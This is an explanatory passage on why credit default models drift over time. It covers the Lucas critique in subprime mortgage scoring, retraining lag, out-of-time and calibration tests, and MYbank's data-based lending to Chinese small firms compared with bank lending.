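Rajan and colleagues describe the failure of mortgage default models before the crisis as a case of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that a relationship estimated from past behaviour can break down when people have a reason to behave differently. When investors use a default model to value a pool of mortgages, they pay only for the facts that go into the model. Lenders then stop collecting other facts, so the same score comes to stand for a riskier borrower, and the model's predictions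 get worse as the market relies on it more.

If this is right, using a longer loan history does not help, and may hurt, because it mixes loans from before and after the change. A more sophisticated model fitted to the same old loans has the same problem. Lenders and rating agencies can refit the model once enough loans made under the new conditions have been repaid or defaulted, but the correction comes late. Standard & Poor's, whose ratings investors relied on, raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the value of subprime securities had collapsed. A model that underestimates risk in the boom and is corrected only in the bust makes credit more procyclical.

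### House prices and other explanations

House prices fell while many of these loans were outstanding, which could explain the errors even if lenders' behaviour had not changed. Rajan and colleagues tested this by refitting the model each year and then adding the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no lender could have known when making it.

| Loans made in | Error, model fitted to 1997–2000 | Error, model refitted each year | Error, refitted and given later house prices |
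|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices account for about 40% of the refitted model's error on 2005 loans and 60% on 2006 loans, with error measured in percentage points of the default rate. They account for almost none of the error on loans made from 2001 to 2004, most of which were followed by two years of rising prices.

The refitted figures understate the errors a lender would have made at the time. To predict defaults on 2006 loans, Rajan and colleagues used two-year outcomes for loans made through 2005, some of which nobody could know until late 2007. That lender would have had to rely on older loans.

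An, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, ran a similar test with a shorter gap. They fitted models to subprime loans made in 2003 and applied them to loans made in 2006. Even with a perfect forecast of house prices, the models could predict over 40% fewer defaults than occurred. An and colleagues found that a poor house price forecast added to the error, but by less than the changes in how the borrower and loan variables related to default.

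Neither test can fully separate the effect of house prices from that of lenders' behaviour. Almost all the training loans date from years of rising prices, so they include few examples of what borrowers do when they owe more than the house is worth. Even with a 15% fall in prices as an input, a model trained on these loans has little data from which to estimate how many borrowers will default. State averages also hide neighbourhoods where prices fell much further. Some of the remaining error in the last column of the table may therefore still come from house prices.

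Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues put more weight on house prices in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008). They found that loans from 2005 and 2006 were riskier, mainly because borrowers had put in less of their own money, but that weaker underwriting alone cannot explain the rise in foreclosures. Rajan and colleagues summarise this evidence as showing that analysts could have predicted how strongly foreclosures would respond to a fall in house prices, but thought such a fall unlikely. This fits the over-optimism that Bordalo and colleagues describe, which lenders could not correct by ranking their borrowers better.

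Rajan and colleagues also lacked data on how much each lender securitised, so they had to compare years. Anything else that changed steadily between 1997 and 2006 could produce a similar trend. They ruled out some alternative explanations. If cheaper funding had led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, the range of interest rates at a given credit score should have widened, but it narrowed. If borrowers had manipulated their credit scores, the scores should have dropped again soon after the loan, especially for people with low scores, but Rajan and colleagues found the opposite. They also cite a study by Keys and colleagues, which compared loans with similar measured risk and found more defaults among those that were easier to securitise. That study does not rely on comparing years, so it is the best evidence that securitisation weakened screening.

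The loss of soft information is probably not the only reason default models fail. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) report in *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?* that such models, including machine learning ones, also failed on mortgages made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Lenders still sold mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but both companies were returning more faulty loans, which gave lenders a reason to check more carefully. The loss of soft information is therefore unlikely to explain those later failures. Kiefer and Mayock suggest that the link between what a lender sees at application and what later happens to the borrower's income and home changes from year to year.

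Falling house prices and weaker screening probably each account for a substantial part of the missed defaults in 2005 and 2006, and models likely also drift for unrelated reasons. It is less clear whether models made the cycle worse than human underwriters would have. Freddie Mac's underwriters had ranked loans about as well as chance, and Howes and Weitzner found that banks know least about their borrowers when house prices are rising quickly.

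### What carries over to machine learning

The Lucas critique applies to any model that learns from past loans. In the example of the 100 applicants, a machine learning model with the same inputs would also predict a default rate of 6%, because the data don't distinguish the applicants the loan officer used to reject from the rest.

This problem is most serious when a bank first hands its lending over to a model. The model is trained on loans that loan officers approved after turning away other applicants for reasons they never recorded. If the bank then removes the officers, it loses those unrecorded checks, as the subprime lenders did, but in months rather than years. A lender that has always been automated has no such checks to drop, so its past loans are a better guide to its new ones. It can still become less careful in other ways, such as by no longer verifying applicants' reported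 incomes.

More detailed data should reduce the loss of information. A loan officer's phone call would reveal that an employer had cut an applicant's hours, but so would smaller wage payments into a bank account. The subprime models had no such data. However, some newer data are easier to manipulate than a credit history built up over years. An applicant who learns that a lender looks at average bank balances can borrow from a relative for a month to raise theirs.

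Who bears the losses matters as much now as it did for mortgages. A lender that keeps its loans bears the losses from its mistakes, but many online lenders depend on investors to buy theirs. Those investors receive far more data on each loan than subprime investors did, but a lender that sells all its loans still gains little from learning something its buyers cannot see.

Mortgages are a harder case than most online loans for two reasons. They last for decades, and Rajan and colleagues needed two years to label a default, while a lender that makes six-month loans to shops can learn of a change and retrain its model within a year. House prices also affect mortgage lenders more directly than unsecured lenders, though unsecured borrowers can still lose their jobs or customers.

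## Testing default models on loans from other years

Researchers often wait two years before they label a US mortgage as good or bad, and the economy can turn in that time. To see how much this matters, they run out-of-time tests, training a model on loans from one period and testing it on loans from another. In most of these tests, the models still rank borrowers fairly well but predict far too few defaults in bad years and far too many in good ones.

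### The retraining loop

When lenders retrain their models, they replace older loans in the data with newer ones. If the newest loans with known outcomes are two years old, a lender enters a recession with a model trained on loans from the boom. By the time it has data on the recession, the recovery may have begun, and the lender then judges new applicants with a model trained on the recession.

An example with invented numbers shows how lending can swing as a result. In a good year, 2% of applicants would default within two years if the lender approved everyone, and in a bad year 8% would. Applicants fall into five equal-sized groups, which default at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 2.25 times the average rate. The lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of default is below 5%, its break-even point. With correct predictions, it would approve everyone in a good year, because even the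 riskiest group would default at 4.5%. In a bad year it would approve only the two safest groups, because the middle group would default at 6%.

The economy has two bad years in every ten. The lender retrains its model every year, and the newest loans whose outcomes it knows are two years old. For now, assume that it also learns how the applicants it rejected would have fared. The table shows the share of applicants it approves, by the number of years of loans in its training data.

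| Year | Default rate among all applicants | Correct predictions | Trained on 1 year of loans | Trained on 4 years | Trained on 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 and 3 (recession) | 8% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 2% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 2% | 100% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 and 7 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
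| 9 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The lender that trains on one year of loans approves everyone throughout the recession and loses money on three of the five groups. In the first two years of the recovery, it rejects those three groups, although it could lend to them at a profit.

Training on four years makes the tightening milder but longer. Approvals fall to 60% instead of 40% and don't fully recover until the sixth year of the recovery. The longer window doesn't reduce the loose lending in the recession, because all four years of training data are still good years.

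A ten-year window always contains two bad years, so the predicted average stays at 3.2% and the lender approves 80% of applicants every year. The lender is a little too strict in good years and much too lenient in bad ones, but its lending doesn't swing. Bankers call an estimate averaged over good and bad years "through-the-cycle", and one that reflects current conditions "point-in-time".

The lender with correct predictions cuts approvals from 100% to 40% as soon as the recession begins. It avoids the losses, but its approvals follow the economy more closely than those of any other lender in the table. More accurate prediction can therefore make credit more procyclical, unless the lender also changes its cutoff.

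The lender that trains on one year of loans lags the economy, so it sustains credit in the recession and slows the recovery. This holds only if the recession is short. In a four-year recession, the lender would tighten in the third year, while firms and households were still losing income. A lender whose loans last only six months could tighten within the first year. Losses may also force any lender to cut back during a recession, whatever its model predicts.

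### Applicants the lender turns down

In practice, a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In the boom, the lender in the example approves all five groups and later knows its losses on each. After it cuts back to the two safest groups, it gets no new information about the other three.

How the lender handles its lack of recent loans to the three riskier groups affects how soon lending recovers. If it keeps using its last loans to these groups, which date from the recession, it may go on rejecting applicants who have become safe. If it trains only on its recent loans, it can instead underestimate the risk, because a decision tree with no risky borrowers in its data gives a risky applicant the default rate of the most similar borrowers it does have, who are safer.

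Lenders can get some of the missing labels by approving a small random sample of the applicants they would normally reject. In the example, 150 loans spread evenly over the three riskier groups would produce about 4 defaults at good-year rates and about 17 at bad-year rates. That difference is large enough to tell a recovery from a recession, but the lender has to wait two years to see it.

A lender can also buy credit bureau records to see how the people it rejected repaid other lenders, or use data from elsewhere. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, mentions a phone-based loan product in East Africa whose developers had no suitable local data and used records from another country in the region. The model then depends on borrowers in the two countries behaving alike.

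### Training on one year and testing on another

In 2020, Kiefer and Mayock ran one of the most thorough out-of-time tests, using millions of US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. The data include both loans that lenders sold to investors and loans they kept. They counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or entered foreclosure, or the lender wrote the loan off. By this measure, the default rate on home-purchase loans was 3.5% for those made in 2004, 11.8% for 2007 and 1.4% for 2015.

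A vintage is all the loans made in one period. Kiefer and Mayock trained a logistic regression on each of 13 yearly vintages and tested each model on all 13, which gives 169 pairs of training and test years. The inputs were facts a lender has at application, including the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the debt-to-income ratio and whether the interest rate was fixed.

For each pair of training and test years, the expected number of defaults is the sum of the predicted chances of default. The error is the difference between expected and actual defaults, as a percentage of actual defaults. If a model predicts 63 defaults and 100 occur, the error is −37%. In the 13 pairs where the training and test years are the same, the regression's error is zero by construction, so the meaningful test is on the other 156 pairs.

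These are some of the results for home-purchase loans. The predicted default rates follow from the errors and the actual rates.

| Training loans | Test loans | Error in number of defaults | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | −37% | 7.4% | 11.8% |
| 2007 | 2006 | +47% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| 2015 | 2007 | −85% | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| 2007 | 2015 | +363% | 6.6% | 1.4% |

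The model trained on 2007 loans predicted too many defaults for every other year. Even a one-year gap between the training and test loans caused large errors in both directions, and the errors were larger for refinancing loans. For those loans, the model trained on 2006 data underpredicted 2007 defaults by 52%, and the model trained on 2007 data overpredicted 2006 defaults by 113%.

Prediction errors depended more on how different the economy was than on how many years separated the training and test loans. The regression trained on purchase loans from 2012 predicted defaults on loans from 2013 to 2016 with errors between −20% and +5%. Those were all years of rising house prices and falling unemployment. Similarly, Rajan, Seru and Vig found that their model of subprime defaults stayed accurate on average for a year or two in the calm late 1990s.

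#### With a perfect economic forecast

Kiefer and Mayock tested whether perfect economic forecasts would help a lender avoid these errors. They added as inputs the actual changes in local house prices, local unemployment and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known when making the loan.

With these inputs, the error in predicting 2007 defaults from 2006 loans shrank from −37% to −12% for purchase loans and from −52% to −32% for refinancing loans. The models still did badly over longer gaps. The regression trained on 2005 purchase loans predicted 109% too many defaults for 2015, and the one trained on 2015 loans predicted 74% too few for 2005. Among loans made after the housing crisis, a model trained on 2009 purchase loans predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015.

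Even a perfect forecast was not enough, partly because the effect of each input on default also changed. Among purchase loans made in 2007, borrowers with almost no deposit were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than borrowers who had put down at least 40%. Among those made in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. A small deposit matters more when house prices fall, because a buyer who put down 5% owes more than the house is worth once its price drops by more than about 5%.

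Kiefer and Mayock found the same pattern in a long-running survey of US households. Among homeowners with mortgages in the 1999 to 2003 surveys, those with a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher were about 1 percentage point more likely to owe more than their house was worth two years later. In the 2009 survey, they were 5.3 points more likely. By contrast, the share of income spent on mortgage payments predicted that same share two years later about equally well throughout.

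A default model that uses the loan-to-value ratio is thus partly a forecast of house prices. If it is trained on loans from years of rising prices, it gives the deposit too little weight and underestimates risk most for borrowers with the smallest deposits.

### Training on a mix of years

One remedy is to train on good and bad years together, as Kiefer and Mayock did by using every vintage except the one they were testing. Their training data resembles the through-the-cycle data that bank capital rules refer to, but it gives the model an unfair advantage, because a lender in 2007 could not have trained on loans from 2008 to 2016.

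The table gives the errors for purchase loans. The two right-hand columns also include the changes in the economy after each loan.

| Loans made in | Actual default rate | Regression | Regression, later economy known | Random forest, later economy known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.1% | +47% | −7% | +119% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −55% | −4% | +216% |
| 2010 | 3.3% | +30% | +18% | +135% |
| 2013 | 1.8% | +84% | +9% | −51% |
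| 2015 | 1.4% | +111% | +32% | −27% |

Training the regression on a mix of years prevented the worst errors. A regression trained on a single year could miss 85% of the 2007 defaults, while one trained on the mix missed 55%. That is still a large error, but an expected one, because a through-the-cycle estimate is too low in bad years and too high in good ones. The model trained on the mix became accurate for 2007 only when it was also given the actual path of the economy.

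The results for refinancing loans are a reason not to rely too much on this finding. When given the actual later economic conditions, the mixed-year regression overpredicted defaults by 303% for 2014 and 563% for 2015, which was worse than any regression trained on a single year.

A lender that uses the mixed-year regression without an economic forecast would approve too many people in 2007 and too few in 2015, but its standards would hardly change from year to year. Those steady standards may be better for the credit cycle than accurate predictions, though the lender would need enough capital to absorb the losses in bad years.

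#### The random forest

Kiefer and Mayock also trained random forests that included later economic conditions as inputs. The forests were usually less accurate than the regressions, especially on loans made after the crisis. Training on mixed years prevented the most extreme underestimates but made some errors worse. For 2007 purchase loans, the forests trained on single years had errors between −96% and +55%, while the mixed-year forest predicted more than three times the actual number of defaults.

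This is weak evidence against machine learning, partly because Kiefer and Mayock counted the two models' predicted defaults differently. They added up the regression's default probabilities, but for the forest they counted only the loans that at least 70% of its 2,000 trees classified as defaults.

Adding up default probabilities and counting the loans classified as defaults can give very different totals. If 1,000 similar loans each have a 10% chance of default, the probabilities add up to 100 expected defaults. But similar loans get similar votes, so classifying each loan will tend to count either almost none or almost all of them as defaults. In Kiefer and Mayock's results, the forest trained on 2007 purchase loans classified only 543 of the 2015 loans as defaults, when 9,619 defaulted. Most likely, few of the 2015 loans reached the threshold once house prices were rising.

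Kiefer and Mayock chose the 70% threshold using only loans from 2004, and a threshold that suits one year may not suit another. They also trained each tree on equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults, although only about 12% of loans defaulted even in the worst year. Lenders that train on balanced samples usually correct the predictions for this afterwards.

The forests also had few inputs. Kiefer and Mayock point out that forests do best with many inputs, and that the main drivers of mortgage default, such as the credit score, affect risk in a consistent direction that a regression captures well. Their study is good evidence that models using a few facts from the application get the level of defaults wrong when the economy changes, but much weaker evidence about a lender that uses a modern model with hundreds of inputs.

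### Ranking and calibration

Kiefer and Mayock tested the models' calibration, not how well they ranked borrowers. A lender that always lends to the safest 60% of its applicants needs only a good ranking to choose them, so calibration errors would not change how much it lends, though they would lead it to charge the wrong interest rates. A lender that approves everyone whose predicted default risk is below a fixed cutoff lends more when its predictions are too low and less when they are too high. Calibration errors therefore contribute to swings in the amount of credit, while ranking errors mostly affect who gets it.

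Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) tested both using personal loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model on about 135,000 loans made in 2013 and tested them on about 293,000 loans made in 2016.

Default rates in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, although there was no recession in those years. All three models ranked the 2016 loans no worse than 2013 loans held back from training, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66. Training on 2016 loans instead would have improved the AUC by less than 0.02. A lender that checked only the AUC would have concluded that its model was fine.

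Shoeibi and colleagues sorted the 2016 loans into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compared the predicted and actual default rates in each. The two rates differed by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points for all three models. Gradient boosting ranked borrowers slightly better than the regression, but its predicted default rates were about as far off.

Shoeibi and colleagues then shifted all the predictions by the same amount in log-odds, so that their average matched the actual 2016 default rate. A shift of about the size needed turns a predicted 10% into roughly 15%, and 30% into roughly 41%, without changing how borrowers rank. The shift cut the average gap to between 0.5 and 3 points. This single adjustment fixed most of the error, but it required the 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when making the loans.

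The test can't easily detect small changes in how the inputs relate to default, because the models ranked borrowers only modestly better than chance. When Shoeibi and colleagues deliberately altered some of the labels to test their checks, only the largest change stood out, and it was clear only for the random forest.

The rise in defaults may also be partly an artefact, because the dataset leaves out loans that were still open when LendingClub's records ended. Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from this omission. Suppose 10 of 100 recent loans have defaulted, 30 have been repaid early and 60 are still open, of which 6 will default later. The true default rate is 16%, but leaving out the open loans gives 10 out of 40, or 25%. Counting the open loans as repaid would give 10%, which is too low.

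### Models with richer data

Research from China gives a more favourable picture of machine learning under stress. In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) used transaction-level data from a large Chinese fintech firm to compare a machine learning model that used non-traditional data with the traditional kind of model banks use to predict losses and defaults.

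Gambacorta and colleagues compared the models in normal times and after a sudden shock, when the Chinese authorities tightened the rules on shadow banking (lending outside ordinary banks). Lending fell and credit conditions worsened, for reasons unrelated to the fintech firm's own borrowers. The researchers found that the machine learning model with non-traditional data predicted losses and defaults better than the traditional models after the shock. Its advantage was smaller for borrowers with a longer credit history.

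Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, made a similar comparison using 1.8 million loans from a Chinese online bank. They also found that big data and machine learning predicted defaults better than bank scorecards, both in normal times and during large shocks.

These findings conflict with Kiefer and Mayock's less than they seem to. Gambacorta and colleagues tested which of several models predicts better under stress, while Kiefer and Mayock tested whether the predicted number of defaults was right. If 10% of borrowers default, a model that predicts 6% is more accurate than one that predicts 4%, but both would lead a lender to approve too many people.

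The Chinese data cover May to September 2017, so the training and test loans were probably months apart, whereas Kiefer and Mayock's were up to 12 years apart. The shocks were also very different. A regulatory squeeze reduces the supply of credit, which hurts borrowers who depend on new loans to repay old ones. It does not cause the widespread job losses and falling house prices that made US mortgage defaults more than three times as common in 2007 as in 2004.

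The data probably account for much of the rest. Kiefer and Mayock gave the random forest the same few inputs as the regression, so they tested only the algorithm. In the Chinese study, the machine learning model also had information that the banks' models lacked.

Some evidence from the United States supports this explanation. In *Predicting Consumer Default*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2019) combined a neural network with gradient boosting to predict who would fall 90 days behind on any debt within two years. They used over 200 variables from the credit files of a million households between 2004 and 2015. They trained each model on one quarter and tested it on data from eight quarters later, when a lender would just have been able to observe the training outcomes.

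The model's average prediction followed the sharp rise in defaults before and during the 2007–2009 crisis and the fall afterwards. Its AUC was above 0.92 in every period. A conventional credit score got worse at telling risky borrowers from safe ones during the crisis, while the model's performance stayed stable.

Albanesi and Vamossy had an easier task than a lender deciding on a new mortgage. They made predictions for everyone with a credit file, including people already behind on their payments, and 34% of their sample fell 90 days behind within two years. Their inputs include late payments, which rise early in a downturn, so the average predicted risk of default rises too. The facts on a mortgage application change much less, because lenders approve only people who meet their standards.

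The predictions of such a model adjust somewhat without retraining, because its inputs change with the economy. This makes them more accurate, but it would also lead a lender with a fixed cutoff to reject more applicants early in a downturn. Richer data may therefore solve much of the problem that Kiefer and Mayock found and still make credit more procyclical than it would be with a slow, inaccurate model.

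All of these studies are several years old. The paper by Gambacorta and colleagues appeared in the *Journal of Financial Stability* in 2024, but its data are from 2017. The newer LendingClub test uses current methods but does not include a recession.

### What a lender could have known at the time

Kiefer and Mayock's pairs of years include many that no lender could have used, such as training on 2015 loans to predict defaults in 2007. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) instead used only the defaults that had happened by the time of each prediction. They took 200,000 Freddie Mac mortgages from each year between 1999 and 2019, and trained logistic regressions for the end of each year from 2006 to 2018. They then predicted the seven-year default rate for the six most recent vintages and compared it with the actual rate.

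A lender in this position can count every loan that has not yet defaulted as a good one, which makes recent loans look safer than they are. It can wait until loans are seven years old and rely on old data. Or it can correct for age, using older vintages to estimate what share of defaults usually appears by a given age. The table gives the typical size of the error in the predicted default rate, whether too high or too low.

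| Training data | Models trained 2006–2012 | Models trained 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults so far, with all other loans counted as good | 66% | 59% |
| Only loans old enough to have full outcomes | 78% | 116% |
| Defaults so far, corrected for age | 49% | 26% |
| Later outcomes, which no lender had | 3% | 3% |

The second row shows the retraining loop in real data. Between 2013 and 2018, the newest loans with seven years of history were from around the housing crisis. A prediction can be too low by at most 100%, so a typical error of 116% means these models mostly predicted far too many defaults. A lender that waited for complete outcomes would have been too strict for years into the recovery.

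Counting unfinished loans as good made default predictions too low in both periods. Like a boom, this error lowers predicted defaults, because it makes a lender's newest loans look like its best. A fast-growing lender is more exposed because recent loans make up more of its data.

Correcting for age more than halved the error after 2012 but helped less in the crisis, when default rates were still 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the corrected models predicted. The correction assumes that recent loans default at the same pace as older ones did, and a crisis changes that pace. The results in the last row use information from the future, but they suggest that simple models can do well if the labels are right.

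The ranking was again affected much less. Training on unfinished outcomes lowered the AUC by only about 0.05 compared with training on the later outcomes.

Yin and colleagues describe their mortgage results as exploratory, because they chose parts of the analysis after seeing the data. They then published a plan before repeating the exercise on 1.4 million small-business loans and 3.9 million US civil court cases. Correcting for age reduced the error by at least 73% in both.

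Some lenders use software that raises an alarm when default rates change, to help them decide when to retrain. Unfinished outcomes can also cause errors in this software. On the mortgage data, one common method raised 15 false alarms that the default rate had fallen. Correcting for the loans' age cut these to between 2 and 4, but the software then missed more of the real changes, so the total number of mistakes stayed about the same. In theory, methods that choose the training period automatically can do worse with more data, because with enough loans they detect that the newest ones have defaulted less so far and discard the older loans, whose outcomes are most complete.

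#### How often lenders retrain

There seems to be no good public data on how often lenders retrain their models, and researchers set their own schedules in published tests. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) have a model choose each year whether to do nothing, recalibrate, retrain or do both. Retraining uses loans from the previous three years. They assume that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating, which may be reasonable but isn't based on measurements from a lender. Mwesigwa and colleagues, who spent nine months studying lenders and data scientists in Nairobi, found that teams decide what counts as good performance partly by negotiation, so test results alone may not determine when a lender retrains.

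Retraining more often has limited benefit because lenders must wait to see how loans turn out. If outcomes take two years, a lender that retrains every month has newest labelled loans that are 24 to 25 months old. If it retrains once a year, they are 24 to 36 months old, so monthly retraining provides data that is about half a year newer on average. Neither schedule gives the lender any data on how loans made in the past two years will turn out.

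To react sooner, a lender can train on an early sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months. But these signs are a poorer guide to eventual losses, because some borrowers who miss a payment catch up and others default much later. Alternatively, a lender can keep the model's ranking of borrowers and adjust the level of its predictions to current economic data, as the US lending company Upstart does every month.

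## Ant Group's loans to small Chinese firms

The best evidence on how much model-based lenders lend when conditions change comes from MYbank, an online bank that Ant Group founded in 2015 to serve small firms. Tests of default predictions can't show this. *The Big Tech Lending Model* (Liu, Lu and Xiong, 2022) puts big tech lending in China at $516 billion in 2019, about 90% of the world total, and describes MYbank as the world's largest big tech lender to small and medium-sized firms.

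*Data versus Collateral* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that MYbank's lending did not follow local house prices, while traditional banks' lending did. This is the main evidence that lending based on data dampens the credit cycle. It is good evidence about differences between cities but much weaker on the effects of a national recession.

### How MYbank lends and collects

Ant owns Alipay, a payment app with more than a billion users. Ant's major shareholder is Alibaba, which runs Taobao and Tmall, China's largest online marketplaces. MYbank at first lent mainly to sellers on those sites. In 2017, Ant began promoting QR codes that let ordinary shops and restaurants take Alipay payments, and MYbank started lending to them too. By 2022, according to Liu and colleagues, sellers on Alibaba's platform made up less than 15% of MYbank's loans.

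MYbank's machine learning model combines payment records, facts about the owner, credit history and outside information such as customer reviews. Two especially important inputs are transaction volume, which is the value of the payments a firm takes each month, and a network score, which measures how central the firm is among Alipay users based on its payments, the owner's investments and social interactions. A noodle shop that takes money from 500 customers and pays ten suppliers through Alipay would probably have a higher network score than a firm that receives the same sum from a single client.

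Applying for a MYbank loan takes three minutes and the decision takes one second, with no employee involved. The loans are small and short. In data from 2017 to 2019, the median MYbank balance was 6,900 yuan ($975), against 60,000 yuan for unsecured bank credit and 300,000 yuan for bank credit with collateral. MYbank updates each borrower's limit and interest rate a couple of times a month. It usually raises the limits of Alibaba sellers shortly before 11 November, the platform's biggest sales day, when they need to buy stock.

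When a payment falls due, MYbank deducts it from the borrower's Alipay or bank account. Because many customers pay through Alipay, MYbank can often take its share of a merchant's revenue as it arrives. An ordinary bank may not be able to do this, since a firm can keep its accounts elsewhere. The platform can also downgrade or exclude a borrower who defaults, and a Taobao seller who is excluded loses her customers as well as her credit.

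### Comparing three kinds of credit

The researchers took a random sample of more than 2 million MYbank borrowers and followed them monthly from January 2017 to April 2019. They matched these records with the firms' secured and unsecured bank loans. Most of the firms had no bank loans. About 47,000 had secured bank credit and 120,000 had unsecured, so the comparisons within the same firm use only a small part of the sample.

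The estimates here come from the 2020 working paper *Data vs collateral*. The slides the team presented in September 2021 under the same title contain the same estimates, and the abstract of the published version reports the same pattern.

Cities with expensive houses also have richer owners and bigger firms, so a simple comparison of cities would mislead. The researchers therefore used fixed effects, which are separate averages that a regression subtracts before making comparisons. Each firm has one average for its MYbank loans and another for its bank loans, which removes lasting differences between firms and between a firm's two lenders. Each kind of credit also has an average for each month, which removes nationwide changes in that kind of credit.

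The remaining question is whether each kind of credit to firms also rises more in a city when house prices there rise more than elsewhere.

The researchers estimated elasticities in two joint comparisons, one for firms with secured bank credit and one for firms with unsecured bank credit.

| A 1% rise in | MYbank credit | Secured bank credit | MYbank credit | Unsecured bank credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
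| Local house prices | −0.06 | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Local GDP | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| The firm's own sales | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.003 |
| The firm's network score | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

If house prices in a city rose 10% relative to prices elsewhere, secured bank credit there would rise by about 5.6% and unsecured bank credit by about 1.4%. Neither estimate of how MYbank credit responds to house prices is distinguishable from zero. In the full sample of 7 million monthly observations, the MYbank elasticity was 0.002 with a standard error of 0.038. That is precise enough to make a true value above about 0.08 unlikely, so the result does not simply reflect a lack of data.

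The difference between MYbank credit and secured bank credit is statistically clear, but the difference from unsecured bank credit is significant only at the 10% level. That is a weakness because neither lender in the unsecured comparison holds collateral, which makes it the fairer comparison of data-based lending with lending by loan officers.

#### Separating supply from demand

Firms in a city with rising house prices may want to borrow more, regardless of how much lenders are willing to lend. To account for this, the researchers used a stricter set of fixed effects, one for each firm in each month, so that the regression compares only loans the same firm had from MYbank and from a bank in the same month. The gap in house-price elasticity between bank and MYbank credit widened to 1.55 for secured bank credit and 0.89 for unsecured. With a fixed effect for each city in each month instead,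 the unsecured gap was 0.16 and no longer significant, so the estimate for unsecured credit is quite sensitive to the method.

Comparing two loans to the same firm removes the effect of demand only if the firm's demand for both moves together, and it probably doesn't. Secured bank loans tend to pay for larger investments, while Liu and colleagues found that MYbank's borrowers mostly want short-term cash. An owner whose home has gained value might borrow 300,000 yuan from a bank to open a second shop, but she would have no reason to borrow another 7,000 from MYbank. Some of the 0.57 may therefore reflect demand for investment, although the collateral limit probably explains a large part of it.

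#### The land-supply instrument

Causation could also run the other way, with lending pushing up house prices. To rule this out, the researchers used the supply of building land, which local governments in China control and which affects house prices but has little to do with small firms' borrowing. They predicted house prices from the previous year's land supply and its interaction with the national mortgage rate, and used only the predicted part of prices in the credit regressions. The elasticities of credit with respect to house prices were 0.61 for secured bank credit, 0.39 for unsecured bank credit and 0.07 for MYbank, and only the MYbank figure was indistinguishable from zero.

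This supports the main result, but the instrument looks fragile. The estimated effect of land supply on prices is −0.0370 plus 0.0067 times the mortgage rate. At the average rate in the data, about 5.4%, the two terms nearly cancel, so extra land hardly changes prices. The predictions depend mostly on modest movements in the mortgage rate over just over two years. Land sales might also affect small firms directly, for example through construction work.

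### Online sellers and offline shops

The researchers split MYbank's borrowers into online sellers, who trade on Alibaba's marketplaces, and offline merchants, who take Alipay payments but don't sell on those marketplaces. They ran the regressions separately for the amount borrowers used and the credit line MYbank granted.

| A 1% rise in | Credit used, offline | Credit used, online | Credit line, offline | Credit line, online |
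|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own sales | 0.021 | 0.160 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| The firm's network score | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Local GDP | 0.064 | −0.003 | −0.009 | 0.018 |
| Local house prices | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

Online sellers' borrowing responded almost eight times as strongly to their own sales as offline merchants' borrowing did. The estimates imply that if sales fell by 20%, an online seller would borrow about 3.5% less and an offline merchant about 0.5% less. For a MYbank product that lends against a seller's orders and receivables on Taobao, the elasticity was 0.60, so the same fall in sales would reduce borrowing by about 13%. This product comes closest to setting the credit limit as a share of sales. Gambacorta and colleagues acknowledge in the published abstract that big tech credit could "make lending more reactive to changes in firms' business activity".

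Credit lines, by contrast, hardly moved with sales, which suggests that merchants with falling sales mostly chose to borrow less and that MYbank did not cut them off. Jiang (2021) made this point in a webinar presentation, *A discussion of Data vs. Collateral*. In her view, the differences between online and offline firms seem to come from demand for credit rather than its supply.

Liu and colleagues found similar evidence in data from a large retail bank, which they call Bank X, that funds loans jointly with MYbank. The average loan in the joint programme was about 12% of the borrower's credit limit. Borrowers used 27% of their credit lines on average, against 75% and 86% in Bank X's own two programmes. Because borrowers rarely reached their limits, the amount borrowed mostly reflects how much merchants wanted to borrow. MYbank could have cut its limits by a third without much immediate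 effect on its lending, so steady lending is poor evidence that its limits were steady.

The results for credit lines also cover only about a fifth of the contracts, nearly all with offline merchants. The lines did respond to the network score, which is based partly on payments, so a long fall in sales could lower a merchant's limit indirectly. A well-designed model would also not respond to one bad month, so estimates based on monthly changes may understate the response to a lasting slump.

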